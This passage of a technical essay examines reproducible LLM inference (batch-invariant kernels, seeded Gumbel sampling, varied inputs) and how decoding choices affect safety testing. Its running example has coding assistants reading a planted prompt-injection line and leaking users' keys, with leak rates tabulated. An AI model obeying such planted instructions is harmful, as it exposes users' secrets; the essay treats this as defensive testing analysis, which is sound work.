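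Failures usually recur without special kernels when the chosen tokens have a clear lead over the alternatives. Exact replay matters more for long agent runs, which Bjarnason and colleagues found can diverge early even under greedy decoding.

Even with batch-invariant kernels, results repeat only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM, according to vLLM's *Reproducibility*. An operator who updates the software must therefore keep the old version to investigate old incidents. On a live server, vLLM can make results reproducible only through batch invariance. For a fixed set of prompts processed offline, it can instead make the scheduling deterministic, but this would not recreate the batches of a live server.

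Operators also need to check that their own model and hardware are batch-invariant. For their student project *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested vLLM's first version of the feature on small models and found that none were batch-invariant. They did not test Qwen3-8B, the model the developers had claimed success with. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* now lists dozens of tested models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, but still describes the feature as beta.

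The SGLang developers provide a test that runs the same prompts in changing batches and counts the different outputs. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), 50 trials with Qwen3-8B gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and always one in deterministic mode.

### What a single greedy test misses

Batch invariance also makes safety tests more informative about the deployed model. If the model refuses a prompt in testing, deployed copies with the same configuration will refuse that exact prompt too, however busy their servers are. With ordinary kernels, the tester sees the result for one batch size, and a copy running at a different batch size might comply.

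But customers rarely send the exact prompts used in a test. Suppose the assistant reads the planted line in a test, and the logit for "Checking" is 0.08 higher than the logit for "Sending". The assistant passes, and would pass every repetition. A customer's project contains different files, which could easily shift the logits by more than 0.08, and that customer's assistant may send the keys. The tester can't tell this from one greedy response. With rounding noise, repeating the prompt under different loads might have exposed the near-tie.

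Testers can find such cases more reliably by sampling on purpose. At temperature 1, a lead of 0.08 gives "Sending" a probability of about 48%, so a few samples would probably reveal it. Sampling also reveals harmful choices that are too far behind for rounding to reach. To have a 95% chance of seeing a response with probability $q$ at least once, a tester needs

$$k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

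samples. For $q = 0.01$, this is 299. A tester with access to the logits could also look for small gaps directly, without waiting for a harmful sample.

The test should include the decoding method customers will get. If the deployed model samples at temperature 1, a greedy test measures the wrong behaviour, as Joshi and colleagues rightly warn. If the deployed model uses greedy decoding, sampled tests are still useful for finding near misses, but their rate of harmful outputs is not the rate customers will see.

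### A recorded seed for each copy

An operator can make copies differ and still replay each one by using batch-invariant kernels, sampling at a temperature above zero, and giving each copy its own random seed.

In SGLang, LMSYS explains, a hash function turns the seed into the random-looking numbers behind the noise that the server adds to the logits. For each candidate token $i$, let $u_i$ be such a number between 0 and 1. The server computes

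$$s_i = \frac{z_i}{T} + g_i, \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

and picks the token with the highest $s_i$. The added term $g_i$ is called Gumbel noise.

This picks each token with exactly the probability that softmax gives it. To see why, rewrite the score as

$$s_i = -\ln\left(\frac{-\ln u_i}{e^{z_i/T}}\right)$$

The token with the smallest fraction has the highest score. If $u_i$ is uniform, $-\ln u_i$ is an exponentially distributed waiting time with an average of 1. Dividing it by $e^{z_i/T}$ gives a waiting time with rate $e^{z_i/T}$, so tokens with higher logits tend to have shorter waits. The probability that token $i$ has the shortest wait is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, $e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, which is the softmax formula.

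For the customer-support agent described earlier, two seeds might give these scores at temperature 1:

| Action | Logit | $u$, first seed | Score, first seed | $u$, second seed | Score, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 2.50 | 0.30 | 2.31 | 0.60 | **3.17** |
| Escalate | 1.35 | 0.80 | **2.85** | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Ask to clarify | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 0.70 | 2.03 |
| Deny | −1.00 | 0.40 | −0.91 | 0.50 | −0.63 |

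The first copy escalates the case and the second looks up the order. Each will repeat its action if an engineer reruns it with its original seed.

A seed alone is not enough for exact replay, because the scores still depend on the logits. If the two highest scores are nearly equal, a rounding difference in the logits can change which is higher, as it can under greedy decoding. Batch-invariant kernels remove that rounding difference.

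Both main serving programs support the combination. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists sampling above temperature zero as compatible with all three attention programs that its deterministic mode can use. SGLang also lets each request specify a seed. vLLM's documentation gives examples of batch-invariant requests with a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42. Their support may still have gaps, since Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded outputs could change when a greedy request was in the same batch.

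In SGLang's deterministic mode, a request that does not specify a seed gets the seed 42 by default. If an operator runs 1,000 coding assistants at a temperature of 0.8 without setting seeds, all 1,000 will respond identically to the same input, although each appears to be sampling. To avoid this, the operator has to give each copy a different seed and store it with the saved context. A retry also needs a new seed, or it will repeat the failure.

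The only benefit of batch invariance here is exact replay. Ordinary kernels with independent sampling would make the copies' choices vary just as much, without the slowdown. Whether exact replay justifies the slower kernels depends on how much an operator expects to learn from it. LMSYS recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

### The harm that sampling can add

Sampling can select a harmful token that greedy decoding would have avoided. Suppose 1,000 coding assistants with identical contexts read the planted line, that only "Sending" and "Checking" have a noticeable probability, and that "Sending" always leads to a leak. With independent seeds at temperature 1, the expected numbers of leaks are:

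| Logit of "Sending" minus logit of "Checking" | Leaks under greedy decoding | Average leaks under sampling |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 7 |
| −1 | 0 | 269 |
| 0.08 | 1,000 | 520 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 731 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 993 |

Sampling leads to fewer harmful choices than greedy decoding when the model favours the harmful choice, and more when it favours the safe one. In the first row, sampling produces only seven leaks on average, but the chance of at least one is 99.9%. If a single leak exposes a master key, greedy decoding is much safer there.

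The net effect of a higher temperature depends on the model. In Henselmans and Prinzhorn's insider-trading scenario, it made DeepSeek give illegal advice far more often but made Mistral do so less often.

Operators can limit the added harm with a lower temperature or with nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold, such as 0.9. Any such setting favors the choice the model strongly prefers, whether that choice is safe or harmful. In the first row, "Checking" has a probability of 99.3%, so nucleus sampling would discard "Sending" and prevent all seven leaks. In the last row, it would discard "Checking", and all 1,000 assistants would leak their keys.

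### Changing the input

Engineers faced a similar problem with repeatable faults in conventional software. In *Data diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1988) proposed changing the input instead of the program. A fault often causes failures only in special cases, so a slightly different input that should give the same result may avoid the failure.

Data re-expression means creating different versions of an input that should all produce the same answer. For example, a program that measures the distance between two points should give the same answer if both points move ten metres east, but a fault that occurs only at certain coordinates may disappear. The system can run the same program on several versions of the input and take a vote. It can also use a retry block, which checks the first result with an acceptance test and, if it fails, tries again with a re-expressed input.

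A follow-up paper by Knight, Ammann and Santos, *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, used differences between results to detect errors. If two versions of an input should give the same output and do not, at least one output is wrong. This method suits language models better than running a second greedy copy on the same input. For example, one coding assistant could read the installation page with the project's files in their usual order, and another could read the same material in a different order, with the task reworded. If only one tries to send the keys, the software can stop and ask the user.

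Changing the input can overcome much wider gaps than rounding can, but it can also turn a good answer into a bad one. If Joshi and colleagues' results for GPT-4o are real measurements, rewording made at least 16% of the model's correct greedy answers wrong.

Re-expression is harder for text than for coordinates. Shifting two points together leaves the distance between them the same, but paraphrasing a request may change what the user asked for. The paraphrase may also leave the cause of the failure in place. If every version of the input includes the planted line, and the line is persuasive in any context, every copy will follow it. Giving copies different inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that they fail independently, and running several versions of each request multiplies the cost.

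### Four options

Varied inputs and seeded sampling can be combined, and either can be used with or without batch-invariant kernels. The table assumes batch-invariant kernels for every option except unmanaged noise:

| Option | Independence of copies | Replay | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged rounding noise | Only at near-ties, and groups of copies share the same errors | Requires a record of every batch | Very little, because the noise depends on traffic, software and hardware |
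| Strict greedy decoding | None for identical inputs on matching servers | Requires the saved context and the same configuration | The operator can prevent variation but cannot add any |
| Seeded sampling | Independent draws if every copy has its own seed, though most copies still make a strongly favoured choice | Also requires the seed | The operator sets the temperature and the seeds, but sampling can add harmful choices |
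| Varied inputs | Can separate copies even when one choice has a clear lead, but with no guarantee | Requires the exact version of the input that each copy received | The operator chooses the changes but can't easily predict their effects |
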